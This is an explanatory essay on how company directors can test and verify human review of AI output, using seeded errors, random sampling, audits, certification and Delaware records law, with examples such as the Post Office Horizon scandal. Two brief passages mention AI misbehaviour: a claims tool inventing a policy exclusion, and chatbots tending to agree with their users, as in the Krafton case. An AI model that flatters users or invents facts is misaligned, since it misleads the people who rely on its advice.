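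An airport's X-ray machine can project a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the picture. Otherwise, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a fake sees a message about it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few fakes to take more training and pass a test before they screen bags again.

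The fakes also help keep screeners alert. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never appear. The hypothetical insurer will face the same problem if its drafting tool becomes so accurate that handlers go weeks without seeing a real error. If planted errors, or seeds, made up 1% of the queue, a handler who reads 50 drafts a day would see one every two working days on average.

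Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find how many it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. About 100 fakes per screener in half a year gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. That is good enough for comparing groups, but for decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 fakes.

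The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners with higher scores on the fakes found the real items more often, and each additional standard deviation in the score went with nearly 50% higher odds of finding one. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on the fakes. The score is therefore more useful for comparing teams or following one team over time than for estimating what share of real weapons a screener would catch. An earlier study found a link between the two kinds of test in one set of data but not in another.

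### A seeded-error test at the insurer

The insurer could adapt the airport method in six steps.

1. **Write the seeds.** A specialist from outside the claims division takes correct drafts on real claims and puts one error into each. Errors that the tool has really made, such as the invented flood exclusion, are the best models. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment with financial briefs, planted figures from the wrong period, figures belonging to another company and numbers with two digits swapped. The insurer's equivalents would be last year's excess, another customer's limit, and £1,540 in place of £1,450. Some seeds should leave out something the customer needs, such as the right to appeal.
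2. **Agree on the answers.** Another specialist reads the seeds mixed with correct drafts, without knowing which are which. The company drops any seed on which the two specialists disagree.
3. **Grade the seeds** from subtle to blatant, and keep the same mix every quarter.
4. **Hide them.** Software puts the seeds into the ordinary queue at random, spread across handlers, days and types of policy. Handlers know that the company runs tests but not when, and their managers don't know either.
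5. **Score the result.** A seed counts as caught only if the handler corrects the planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and they often recognised a planted error without changing their own rating. A handler who feels uneasy about a letter and approves it anyway has not protected the customer.
6. **Remove the seeds.** The software blocks every seeded letter, whatever the handler decides, and puts the correct draft back in the queue for normal review. Staff should try the block on a dummy letter beforehand and afterwards match the number of seeds planted with the number removed. A seed that reaches a customer is a wrongful refusal that the company wrote itself, so it should trigger a call to the head of risk.

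The grading in the third step stops a company from improving its result by planting more obvious errors. *EduPanel*'s experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off the right rating, 41% at three points and 55% at four. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found the same pattern when AI systems did the checking. At *EduPanel*'s rates, a head of claims who chose the planted errors could nearly double her team's score by using four-point errors instead of two-point ones. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the fake threats that the government has approved for use on airport equipment, so operators do not set their own tests.

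### What 62 out of 100 means

Suppose the insurer plants 100 seeds in a quarter and its handlers catch 62. Another 100 seeds of the same difficulty might give 57 or 68, because chance affects which handler gets each letter and how tired that handler is. The 95% interval runs from about 52% to 71%. Ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests.

Even with this rough figure, the directors can now estimate how many wrong letters go out. Handlers changed 300 of the quarter's 30,000 real drafts. If all 300 were wrong and handlers catch 62% of real errors, the tool produced about 484 wrong drafts, and 184 of them went out, or about 61 a month. To meet the board's proposed limit of 50 a month, handlers would have to catch at least two-thirds of the errors. The ends of the interval give 41 and 92 wrong letters a month, so the insurer is probably over the proposed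 limit but can't be sure.

Comparing quarters takes more seeds than most managers would expect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change from one rate to another, at the usual 5% level of significance, a company needs roughly this many in each quarter:

seeds = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 seeds per quarter. With 100 per quarter, the insurer would detect the fall little more than a third of the time. Quarterly scores based on 100 seeds will therefore vary mostly by chance, and management will be tempted to explain every change.

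Scores for individual handlers are less precise. If ten handlers share 100 seeds, each gets about ten, and a handler who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere between 31% and 83%. To match the airport's 100 per person in half a year, the insurer would need 1,000 seeds among 60,000 drafts. That is 1.7% of the queue, which would be practical since the airport projected fakes into 2.9% of its images, but someone would have to write the seeds.

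### Why catches alone mislead

A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error, so any test also needs correct drafts. The company can then measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct drafts that reviewers reject. The insurer's claims handlers change so few drafts that their false-alarm rate can't be much above 1%, but other teams may have higher rates.

Suppose the insurer's fraud analysts check AI summaries of suspicious claims, and a test gives each team 100 wrong summaries and 100 correct ones. The day team catches 62 of the wrong summaries and rejects 10 of the correct ones. The night team catches 80 and rejects 40. A board paper that reported only how many wrong summaries each team caught would make the night team look better.

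Signal detection theory separates skill from strictness by combining the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who only guesses rejects wrong and correct drafts equally often, so her d′ is 0.

| Team | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | d′ |
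|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 62% | 10% | 0.31 − (−1.28) | about 1.59 |
| Night | 80% | 40% | 0.84 − (−0.25) | about 1.09 |

The day team is better at telling wrong summaries from right ones, and the night team catches more only because it rejects more of everything. If the day analysts became strict enough to reject 40% of correct summaries, the same theory predicts that they would catch about 91% of the wrong ones. The theory assumes that a reviewer's doubts about right and wrong drafts follow bell curves of equal width, which is rarely exactly true, so small differences in d′ mean little. *EduPanel*'s experts caught 44% of planted errors overall and wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.13.

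False alarms are hard to record. Buser and colleagues could not calculate them because the airport's system gave only totals, which included many bags rejected for ordinary breaches such as large bottles of liquid. A claims handler may likewise change a correct draft to make it kinder, so the company has to record the reason for each change.

### Two checkers who do not confer

Seeds measure how well reviewers catch errors that somebody thought to plant. The insurer can estimate how many real errors there are by having two people check the same drafts without seeing each other's findings (double blind review). The calculation, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology.

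Suppose a claims specialist and an auditor each read the same 6,000 drafts. The specialist finds 60 errors, the auditor finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The auditor found half of the specialist's errors, so he probably finds about half of all errors. Since he found 50, there should be about 100 in total:

total errors = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100

Between them they found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 errors, so about 20 got past both.

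This works only if the errors that one person misses are no harder than average for the other to find. If the 6,000 drafts also contained 100 refusals that cited a real but irrelevant clause, and both checkers stopped reading at the clause number, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be 100, although the true number would be 200. Fluent AI output is likely to contain many errors that fool both checkers, and these do not affect the estimate. The estimate can instead be too high if the checkers look for different things, for instance if one checks amounts and the other exclusions.

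A company could use an AI model as one of the checkers, but different models can miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so adding a second system can help. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Two AI checkers could therefore agree closely and still overlook every letter that fails to mention the right to appeal. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the systems may also have flagged a lot of sound material.

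### Re-checking letters that have gone out

Outcome sampling is the simplest method. Someone picks finished letters at random and works out from the policy what each decision should have been, preferably before reading the letter. This tests the tool and the handler together, and their combined result is what matters to the customer.

If a check of 300 random letters finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. The insurer sends 10,000 letters a month, so a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong letters, twice the board's limit. It would need to find no errors in a sample of about 600 to be confident of staying under 50. If 61 wrong letters were going out each month, a sample of 300 would have a 16% chance of containing none.

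Random samples also include few cases from small groups. Of 300 letters drawn from a normal quarter, about two would concern the old flood policy for which the tool invented exclusions. The insurer should sample such groups separately. Only 60 letters a month concern that policy, so the insurer could check them all.

### Claims without a draft

Every quarter, the software could pick 30 claims per handler at random and withhold the AI draft, so that the handler writes the letter herself. Random choice matters because a team manager would tend to pick easy claims. A specialist then marks these letters alongside the AI-assisted ones, without knowing which are which.

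The tool can still draft those letters in the background, where the handler can't see them. The company then has two independent answers to each claim, and the specialist needs to look closely only at the claims where the answers differ. Handlers also get practice working without the tool in case it fails, practice the insurer's staff have never had.

The results would take several years to show whether handlers' own skill is fading and whether those who joined after the tool arrived ever acquired it. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 letters of each kind, and ten handlers with 30 claims each write 300 a quarter.

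### Police reports with a flying squirrel in them

At least one commercial product already plants errors in AI drafts. Axon's Draft One uses an OpenAI model to draft police reports from body camera audio. Departments can set it to add silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to make sure that officers read the draft (Stanley, 2024, *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, American Civil Liberties Union). Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use the feature. In Colorado, the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments used it, while Arvada and Westminster had disabled it (Kelley, 2025, *AI Witness*).

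An officer who deletes a planted squirrel has read that line but might still overlook a plausible mistake. In a demonstration that Kelley watched, the software turned a caller's "vape pen" into a "bank pen", and the officer noticed. Planting errors like that one would be a much better test. Local prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-written reports partly because they expect officers to miss such small errors.

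Draft One also deletes each draft when the officer closes the window, and an Axon manager said this was deliberate. EFF, a digital rights group that examined the product in 2025, concluded that a police chief therefore can't find out how often officers correct the AI's mistakes. The insurer's claims system also stores only the letter that was sent, so the insurer would have to start saving drafts before it could run most of these tests.

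Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests something similar. *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, lists the option of "mystery shopping", in which a company gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO's stated expectations are less specific about reviewers' ability to catch errors, but they include a written test plan with a sample size and an error tolerance, a log of overrides with reasons, manageable caseloads, and a report of the test results to senior management.

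### How far to trust the results

A manager who gets a bad score will probably object that the seeds were artificial, and may be right. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 fake threat images from their own airport. About a third looked wrong in some way, such as a gun floating at an odd angle or lying implausibly on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags. This is a good reason to build seeds from real drafts on real claims instead of inventing customers.

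Unrealistic seeds usually make reviewers look better than they are, because odd things are easier to notice. If the manager's objection is right, the true detection rate is therefore probably lower than the measured one. The insurer can check this against its random sample. If the seed results imply that 0.6% of letters go out wrong, but 2% of the letters in the sample are wrong, the seeds are too easy.

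Staff can also learn what the tests look like. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures. They advise replacing more of the fakes, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%. Instant feedback is also risky, because screeners who hear that a bag contains no fake may wrongly assume that it is safe. A handler's letter can wait, so the insurer could give feedback at the end of the week. It doesn't need to keep the programme secret. The airport's screeners knew that it monitored them with fakes, and if testing never stops, the tests measure the attention that staff ordinarily pay.

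Experts do not always agree on what counts as an error. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three specialists assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted social science using the same marking scheme, and their agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping disputed seeds makes the test fair but removes the hardest cases, so the insurer should separately count the disputes in its random sample. If its specialists disagree about 5% of refusals, it should fix the policy wording or the handbook before blaming a handler.

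The tool may also be more accurate than the handlers who check it. The insurer could test this with little work by having a specialist check the 100 drafts that handlers changed in a month, both before and after the change. If handlers made more letters wrong than they corrected, customers would get more accurate letters without the review. It would then be sensible to stop reviewing every letter and spend the hours on the policies where handlers do improve the letters. The board would have to drop the statement "All output subject to human review", and the insurer would still need someone to monitor the error rate and switch the tool off if necessary.

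Handlers spend under two and a half minutes on each draft, so 300 seeded drafts take about 12 of the roughly 1,200 hours they spend on review each quarter. Specialists need more time, because re-checking 600 letters at fifteen minutes each takes 150 hours. That is reasonable for a tool that refuses claims, though a lot for one that drafts meeting notes.

Testing can also damage trust. Handlers who think the company is trying to catch them out may start rejecting drafts to protect themselves, which would show up in the false-alarm rate. Telling staff about the programme in advance and reporting only team results should help, and the samples are too small to judge individuals anyway. Management also has to accept that a low score may be its own fault. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could look up no source figures, 32% with one lookup, 48%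 with three and all of them with nine. People differ from software, but the insurer could repeat its test, giving handlers five minutes a draft, to learn whether they lack skill or time.

### What to put in the board's report

The quarterly report of the insurer's audit committee listed the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch as "not known". After the tests, these rows could replace that entry, again with invented figures.

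| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that handlers corrected | 62 of 100 (range 52% to 71%) | At least 67% needed to meet the limit on wrong letters |
| Weakest type of planted error | Missing information: 5 of 20 | First test |
| Correct drafts that handlers rejected | 0 of 300 | First test |
| Wrong letters in a random sample of those sent | 4 of 600 (range 0.3% to 1.7%) | Limit 0.5% |
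| Wrong letters among those written without the tool | 9 of 300 (3%) | First test |
| Conditions | A specialist outside claims wrote the seeds; tests ran in September, after the supplier changed the model on 4 August | |

Each test result includes the number of cases, so directors can see how little evidence supports some of the figures. It also includes the test conditions, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes that the old seeded errors would not test for. Individual handlers' scores should stay with the claims division. A d′ figure can go in an appendix, since most directors need only the detection and false-alarm rates side by side. A capture-recapture estimate needs a note that the true number of errors may be higher because of errors both checkers missed.

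The committee can act on this page. The estimates from the seeds and the random sample are 61 and 67 wrong letters a month. Both are over the limit of 50, although the ranges are too wide to be certain. Withdrawing the tool would probably make things worse, because letters written without it were wrong more often. Directors could ask the insurer for a checklist of what every refusal must contain, more review time for complicated policies, and a repeat of the test with 300 seeds.

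## How directors can check what they are told

The hypothetical insurer's directors can now read how many planted errors its claims handlers caught. But management ran the test and wrote the page, so the directors still depend on the people they oversee. Delaware law allows directors to rely on management in this way, within limits.

### The right to rely on others

Section 141(e) of the Delaware *General Corporation Law* makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on what officers, employees and board committees present to them. The protection also covers advice from an outsider, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's expertise and the outsider was chosen with reasonable care. Directors can hardly value a company, for example, without an expert. Uebler (2010) notes that Delaware had offered this protection for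 more than six decades.

The main limit on directors' reliance on reports is that it must be in good faith. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), part of an online casebook for law students, says reliance must also be reasonable, though directors aren't expected to verify every detail. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, with no documents in front of them. The court held that a report must at least be pertinent to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". The case concerned the duty of care, not the duty of oversight.

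The requirement that a report be pertinent limits what a director can infer from a report on AI. If the head of claims writes that a person reviews every letter, a director may safely believe that. But the report doesn't support the conclusion that the reviewers catch the errors, and section 141(e) arguably doesn't protect her if she relies on it. She probably wouldn't be liable for that honest mistake. The better reason to check is to find out whether customers are getting the right letters.

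### Internal audit

Internal auditors have access to the company's operations that directors lack. At the insurer, they could pull the claims data, repeat the random sample of sent letters, and confirm that the specialist who planted the errors worked outside the claims division. The company pays them, so they are independent only if they answer to the audit committee.

Auditors examine only what is on the year's plan. Suppose the insurer's team completes 20 audits a year, one of them on an AI system. It can then audit each of the three high-risk systems once every three years, but it never audits the other 61 systems on the inventory or any that were left off it.

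Auditors' skill is another constraint, as APRA found at Australian financial firms, and it is a severe one at frontier developers. An auditor who can't judge whether a letter is right will naturally check the sign-off instead.

### Outside audit

An outside firm brings expertise and some independence from managers, but management usually hires and pays the firm and agrees the scope of its work. The contract sets what the firm examines, so a review of "controls over AI-assisted claims" does not have to test whether the letters are right. Management's summary of the review may also leave out the caveats, so the committee should get the full report directly from the firm.

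Public evidence on how well AI audits work is thin. Some of the best comes from New York City, which since July 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission and publish a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found published audits at 18. In nearly all of those audits, the tool met a common rule of thumb that every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

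Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers could not tell which of the others were breaking it. An employer that expects a bad result can easily avoid publishing one by deciding that the law does not apply, so the good results of 18 employers are weak evidence about the tools at the other 373. In their own company, directors can ask which reviews management considered and then dropped.

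### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the world's first standard for AI management systems, according to *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales. A certifier attests that the company has an organised way of managing AI, with a policy, named responsibilities and risk assessments, but does not check whether the insurer's letters are right. The standard requires companies to decide what to measure and then measure it, but it sets no minimum accuracy, so an insurer could hold a certificate whether its handlers catch 62% of errors or 20%.

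The company chooses and pays the certifier, who may lose a customer by being strict. The company also proposes the scope, so a certificate might cover the IT department but not the claims department. Certifiers generally sample documents and interview staff, with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between. A faulty model update could easily be installed and replaced between visits.

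Some companies make claims that sound like certification but are weaker. Bell cites the mining company Fortescue, whose annual report mentions an AI governance framework "aligned with" ISO 42001 and other standards. A company can describe its framework this way without a certifier's agreement.

The standard is probably too new for anyone to know whether certified companies have fewer AI failures. A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody keeps an inventory and reviews it, so it is useful for screening suppliers. However, a supplier's certificate covers how the supplier manages AI, not how the insurer uses the product.

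### An adviser who works for the board

A board can also hire its own technical adviser. The company still pays, but the committee chair signs the contract, sets the questions and hears the answers first. In two days a quarter, the insurer's adviser could recalculate the detection rate from the raw test results, question the supplier about the model change of 4 August, and tell the chair which rows of the quarterly page looked doubtful.

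The adviser depends on management for access and may know a lot about AI but little about insurance. Many people with the right skills also sell AI projects, so the committee should rule out anyone who hopes to win work from management. Even a good adviser can do harm if directors stop asking questions because an expert is in the room. The board still has to decide how many wrongly refused flood claims the company should tolerate, because technical expertise does not settle that question.

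### Letters, handlers and complaints

Some checks require only a director's time. Before a meeting, she could read ten of the insurer's letters alongside the policies they concern. She needs no knowledge of AI to notice that a letter cites an exclusion that isn't in the policy.

The director can't estimate an error rate by reading ten letters. If 0.6% of letters are wrong, ten random ones will all be right about 94% of the time, which would reassure her without good reason. But ten drafts under the old flood policy, where 18% were wrong, would have included at least one bad draft 86% of the time. She should therefore look where errors are likely, at drafts that handlers changed, refusals that led to complaints, and policies with few customers. She should also pick the cases herself or have software pick them at random, because a manager asked for examples will probably bring good ones.

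Staff can tell a director things no letter would show, such as how long the queue is and what happens to people who work slowly. The handler who deleted the false exclusion would probably have mentioned it if a director had asked her about the tool. People speak more freely without their managers present, and a director who picks names from the staff list will hear from more than the manager's favourites. The method fails when frightened employees give safe answers, or when a director assumes one person's grievance is the full story. A director who hears something alarming should take it to internal audit or the head of risk, and leave instructing the handlers to management.

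Complaints, lawsuits and regulators' findings come from outside the company, but often late and one at a time, so each can look like an isolated grievance. Internal statistics can reveal a problem earlier, but someone has to act on them. At the English hospital where the nurse Lucy Letby murdered seven babies, the rise in deaths justified an investigation long before anyone acted, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, a summary of the public inquiry's findings.

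A company must also check complaints against evidence that does not come from the system people are complaining about. Britain's Post Office failed to do this for about twenty years.

### Horizon

In September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now associated with Fujitsu, in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees already knew the system could show losses that had never happened. A number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known this. Even so, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

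The Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches, using Horizon's figures as proof of theft or fraud. Around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, and some went to prison. By 30 September 2026, victims had received more than £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

Branch operators complained about Horizon almost as soon as it was introduced, and members of Parliament took up their cases. But when Horizon showed a loss, the Post Office treated the operator as a debtor or a thief. Each conviction could then seem like evidence that the system was right. The dispute ended only after about 555 claimants sued and the judge accepted their main arguments.

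An honest review might have ended the Post Office's Horizon scandal sooner. In 2010 the managing director, David Smith, commissioned a report on Horizon to reassure MPs. Its author, Rod Ismay, who ran product and branch accounting, had no terms of reference and listed only reasons for confidence in the system. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*, he agreed at the inquiry that his job had been to present "one side of the coin". Smith testified that he had wanted an honest view, as Computer Weekly reported separately. Both men could be telling the truth, because a manager who knows his boss needs to reassure MPs can guess which answer would be welcome.

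Ismay also reported that the Post Office did not pursue an outside review because the accounting firms Ernst & Young and Deloitte "would propose significant caveats". A director who read this had good reason to ask what the caveats were, because they would probably have been more useful than the rest of the report.

Three years later, a barrister warned the Post Office about the reliability of an expert witness from Fujitsu. According to a submission at a Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry hearing (2024), the board received neither this warning, known as the first Clarke Advice, nor its substance. The submission attributes this to lawyers who missed the advice's significance and to poor procedures for passing legal advice upwards. It also describes executives reacting defensively when Second Sight, an outside firm of investigators, published negative findings about Horizon.

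A submission to the inquiry is not one of its findings, and the inquiry has yet to publish its account of the board. Williams wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the five remaining volumes were some months from completion. *The Post Office Scandal* (IoD, 2024), a study by Britain's Institute of Directors, concludes that the board did not sufficiently address the main risks, and that most directors were ill-equipped to oversee big IT projects or legal risks. An adviser working for the directors would at least have known that accounting software has bugs.

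Horizon was ordinary software, and engineers at the supplier knew about its faults, so someone could have told the board. A language model may make errors that nobody knows about yet.

### When software decides what the board hears

At the insurer, people decided which problems to pass upwards. Companies now also use models to spot anomalies, screen payments and sort internal complaints. Matera points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that such a model determines which risks anyone sees, so he treats a falling alert rate as a possible warning.

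Suppose the insurer uses a model to sort 900 complaints a month and sends the ones marked as serious to the risk function. Over a few months, the number marked as serious falls from 45 to 15 a month. Service may have improved, but somebody may instead have raised the threshold for "serious", or customers may be describing a new problem in words the model doesn't recognise. The count alone can't show which explanation is right.

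A person could check for missed serious complaints by reading 100 chosen at random from the 885 that the model didn't mark. If four are serious, the insurer is probably missing about 35 a month, and the total number of serious complaints may not have fallen at all. Because the sample is small, the true number missed could be anywhere from 14 to 87, but even 14 would nearly double the count. A board that receives alert figures should therefore also see the result of a check on discarded items and the date of the last threshold change.

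### Board packs and AI summaries

AI can also write or shorten board papers, a subject Justice Lee discussed in *ASIC v Bekier*, the Star Entertainment case. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes his account of how "a modest bundle of papers" had grown into "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. Directors respond by reading what looks central and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee thought board packs had also come to serve an unofficial purpose, protecting the people who prepared them from criticism.

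At Star, the directors' assumption was wrong. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* reports that management had put some of the relevant information in appendices or played it down in the chief executive's reports. Mondaq mentions board packs of 300 to 700 pages. At two minutes a page, 500 pages take almost 17 hours to read, so it is obvious why directors might want an AI summary.

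Lee saw "nothing inherently objectionable" in using AI to help digest board papers. Shadow AI Watch, a website on unapproved AI use, reproduces the passage (paragraph 1956 of the judgment). Lee objected to AI becoming an excuse for undisciplined papers, and to "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on summaries that no board policy covers. He wanted the managers who write the pack and the directors who read it to be open about how they shorten information. Technology, he wrote, "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". *The unread board pack* (Maddocks, 2026) explains that he also expected papers to be digestible without AI and did not accept a summary as a substitute for careful reading.

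Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, call this the first Australian case to deal with AI in a board setting. The outcome did not depend on whether a director had used AI, so other judges need not follow the judge's remarks on AI. ASIC's chair endorsed the remarks within days.

It is unclear how many directors rely on AI summaries. Shadow AI Watch cites two surveys. In OnBoard's, 69% of more than 500 board professionals had used AI for board work in the previous six months. In the other, by Diligent and Corporate Board Member, half of American public-company directors used it to prepare for meetings. Only 22% of boards in the Diligent survey had a formal AI policy. OnBoard and Diligent sell software to boards, and their respondents may be keener on such software than most directors. The Australian institute's own research suggests that use remains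 limited.

Section 141(e) fits these tools badly because, according to an American analysis on Mondaq, the right to rely on others assumes that someone accountable is behind the information. A director can question officers and outside experts, who have reputations to lose, and company records go through internal controls. A chatbot's summary has no such backing and probably doesn't count as a company record. The analysis suggests treating the tool as part of the board's own reporting system, with approved products and periodic reviews.

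Directors can test a summarising tool on last year's board packs, because they already know what mattered in them and can see whether the summary kept it. Given the insurer's quarterly page, a tool might well keep the figure for drafts that reviewers changed (1%) and drop the 22 flood drafts, as the monthly template once did. If management uses the same model to write the pack, the pack and the summary may leave out the same thing.

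Bell's lecture leaves open how far a board should insist on knowing how management used AI in its papers, and whether directors' use of AI will encourage longer board packs. It probably will, because a manager who expects software to read the pack has less reason to keep it short.

### Checking the checkers

Every check in this section depends on somebody who could be wrong, and so does any check on that person. If internal audit and an outside firm both work from the insurer's old claims system, which stores only the letters that were sent, neither can see a faulty draft that a handler corrected. A third reviewer using the same data couldn't see it either. A new checker helps most when they start from different evidence, such as the customer's policy or a phone call to the customer.

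The committee can also test the internal auditors. It could add ten letters that it knows are wrong to the 300 they are about to examine, much as the insurer tests its handlers, and count how many the auditors find.

A second opinion from a chatbot can be unreliable because AI models tend to agree with their users. Bell describes a Delaware case in which the chief executive of the video game publisher Krafton wanted to escape a deal that could cost the company $250 million. After the company's lawyers warned him about the risk of a lawsuit, he turned to ChatGPT and followed almost all its recommendations. The court found that this course of action breached the contract.

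When people check each other's work, the last check can be one that a director does without an expert. For example, if a letter cites an exclusion, she can read the policy to see whether the exclusion is there.

### What directors can confirm, and what nobody can

| Claim in a board paper | Who can confirm it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The duty manager can switch the tool off | A director | Watch a practice shutdown |
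| The clause cited in this letter is in the policy | A director | Read both |
| Handlers have time to check drafts | A director, roughly | Sit with a handler; divide review hours by drafts |
| Handlers caught 62 of 100 planted errors | Internal audit or the board's adviser | Recount from the raw results and inspect the planted errors |
| Fewer than 0.5% of letters are wrong | A claims specialist from outside the division | Re-check a large enough random sample |
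| The inventory is complete | A technical specialist, and only roughly | Search network traffic, expenses and contracts |
| No errors get past every checker | Nobody yet | Any estimate misses errors that fool them all |
| The next version of the model will be as reliable | Nobody in advance | Test it again after the change |
| A frontier model will behave in use as it did in tests | Nobody yet | Tests record behaviour without explaining it |

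Whether directors can check a claim themselves depends on the company as well as the claim. A director of the insurer can check a clause number, but a director of a hospital group can't tell whether an AI reading of a scan is right, and would need a radiologist even for a single case. Trying out the next version of the model is also safer for the insurer, because a wrong letter can usually be corrected. Its directors could ask management to try the new version on a few hundred low-value insurance claims and have a specialist check every letter before it goes out.

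## How board records are used as evidence

A director of the hypothetical insurer who compares ten refusal letters with the policies behind them learns something even if nobody records the check, but a judge in a later shareholder suit will learn of it only from a document. Most of these suits end before anyone testifies, while the judge is working from the shareholder's complaint and the company's own papers.

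### How a shareholder gets the minutes

After a committee meeting, the company secretary drafts the minutes, and the committee approves them at its next meeting. Few people read them again unless something goes wrong. Suppose a newspaper reports that the insurer, a Delaware company, refused dozens of flood claims by citing an exclusion that the policies did not contain. A shareholder who wants to sue the directors needs detailed facts first, but cannot yet use the court to force the company to hand over documents.

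Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law helps with this problem by letting shareholders inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath that explains the purpose and describes the records. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also show a "credible basis" for suspecting it.

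Two rulings from 2025 show how low that bar is. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and colleagues, describes how the Delaware Supreme Court revived a trust's attempt to inspect Amazon's records over alleged anticompetitive conduct. The court called the test the "lowest possible burden of proof under Delaware law" and held that lawsuits and investigations that have moved past untested allegations can meet it before any court has decided who is right. In a case about Paramount, a Delaware judge accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources. The newspaper's story about flood claims might therefore be enough to open the insurer's minutes to inspection.

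### What SB 21 put out of reach

Delaware judges had gradually let shareholders see emails and texts as well as formal papers, according to the law firm Cooley. On 25 March 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which limits "books and records" to nine categories for any demand made after 17 February 2025. The two that matter most for oversight of AI are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. Some other categories go back only three years, but Cooley's list gives no time limit for these two.

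The law has two exceptions. If a company has no minutes, or lacks certain other formal records, a court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". A court can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential.

The Court of Chancery first interpreted these exceptions on 22 December 2025, in *Moran v. Unation*. The former chief executive of an events platform had sued for its records, and the company ignored the lawsuit. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court defined a functional equivalent as a document from which a reasonable reader would learn substantially the same things as from the missing record. It ordered the company to produce tax returns and lists of its shareholders in place of financial statements. To prove a compelling need, a shareholder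 must show that the records are "pivotal" to their purpose in requesting them and that the information isn't available elsewhere.

A constitutional challenge to other parts of SB 21 was before the Delaware Supreme Court at the time. The judge in *Moran* noted that the rules on records did not depend on the outcome, because they could be separated from the challenged parts.

Applied to the insurer, the new rules would probably work like this:

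| Record | Can a shareholder inspect it before suing? |
|---|---|
| Approved committee minutes | Yes |
| The quarterly AI page, if the committee made a decision on it | Yes |
| The same page, if the committee only noted it | Arguable, because the category covers materials connected with actions |
| The head of claims' emails about "isolated" errors | Only with a compelling need, or if proper minutes are missing |
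| Raw results of the planted-error tests | Only with a compelling need |

The company may also insist that everything it hands over counts as part of any complaint the shareholder later files. The judge can then read a whole committee paper, even if the complaint quotes only one alarming line from it.

### Two boards that could show what they did

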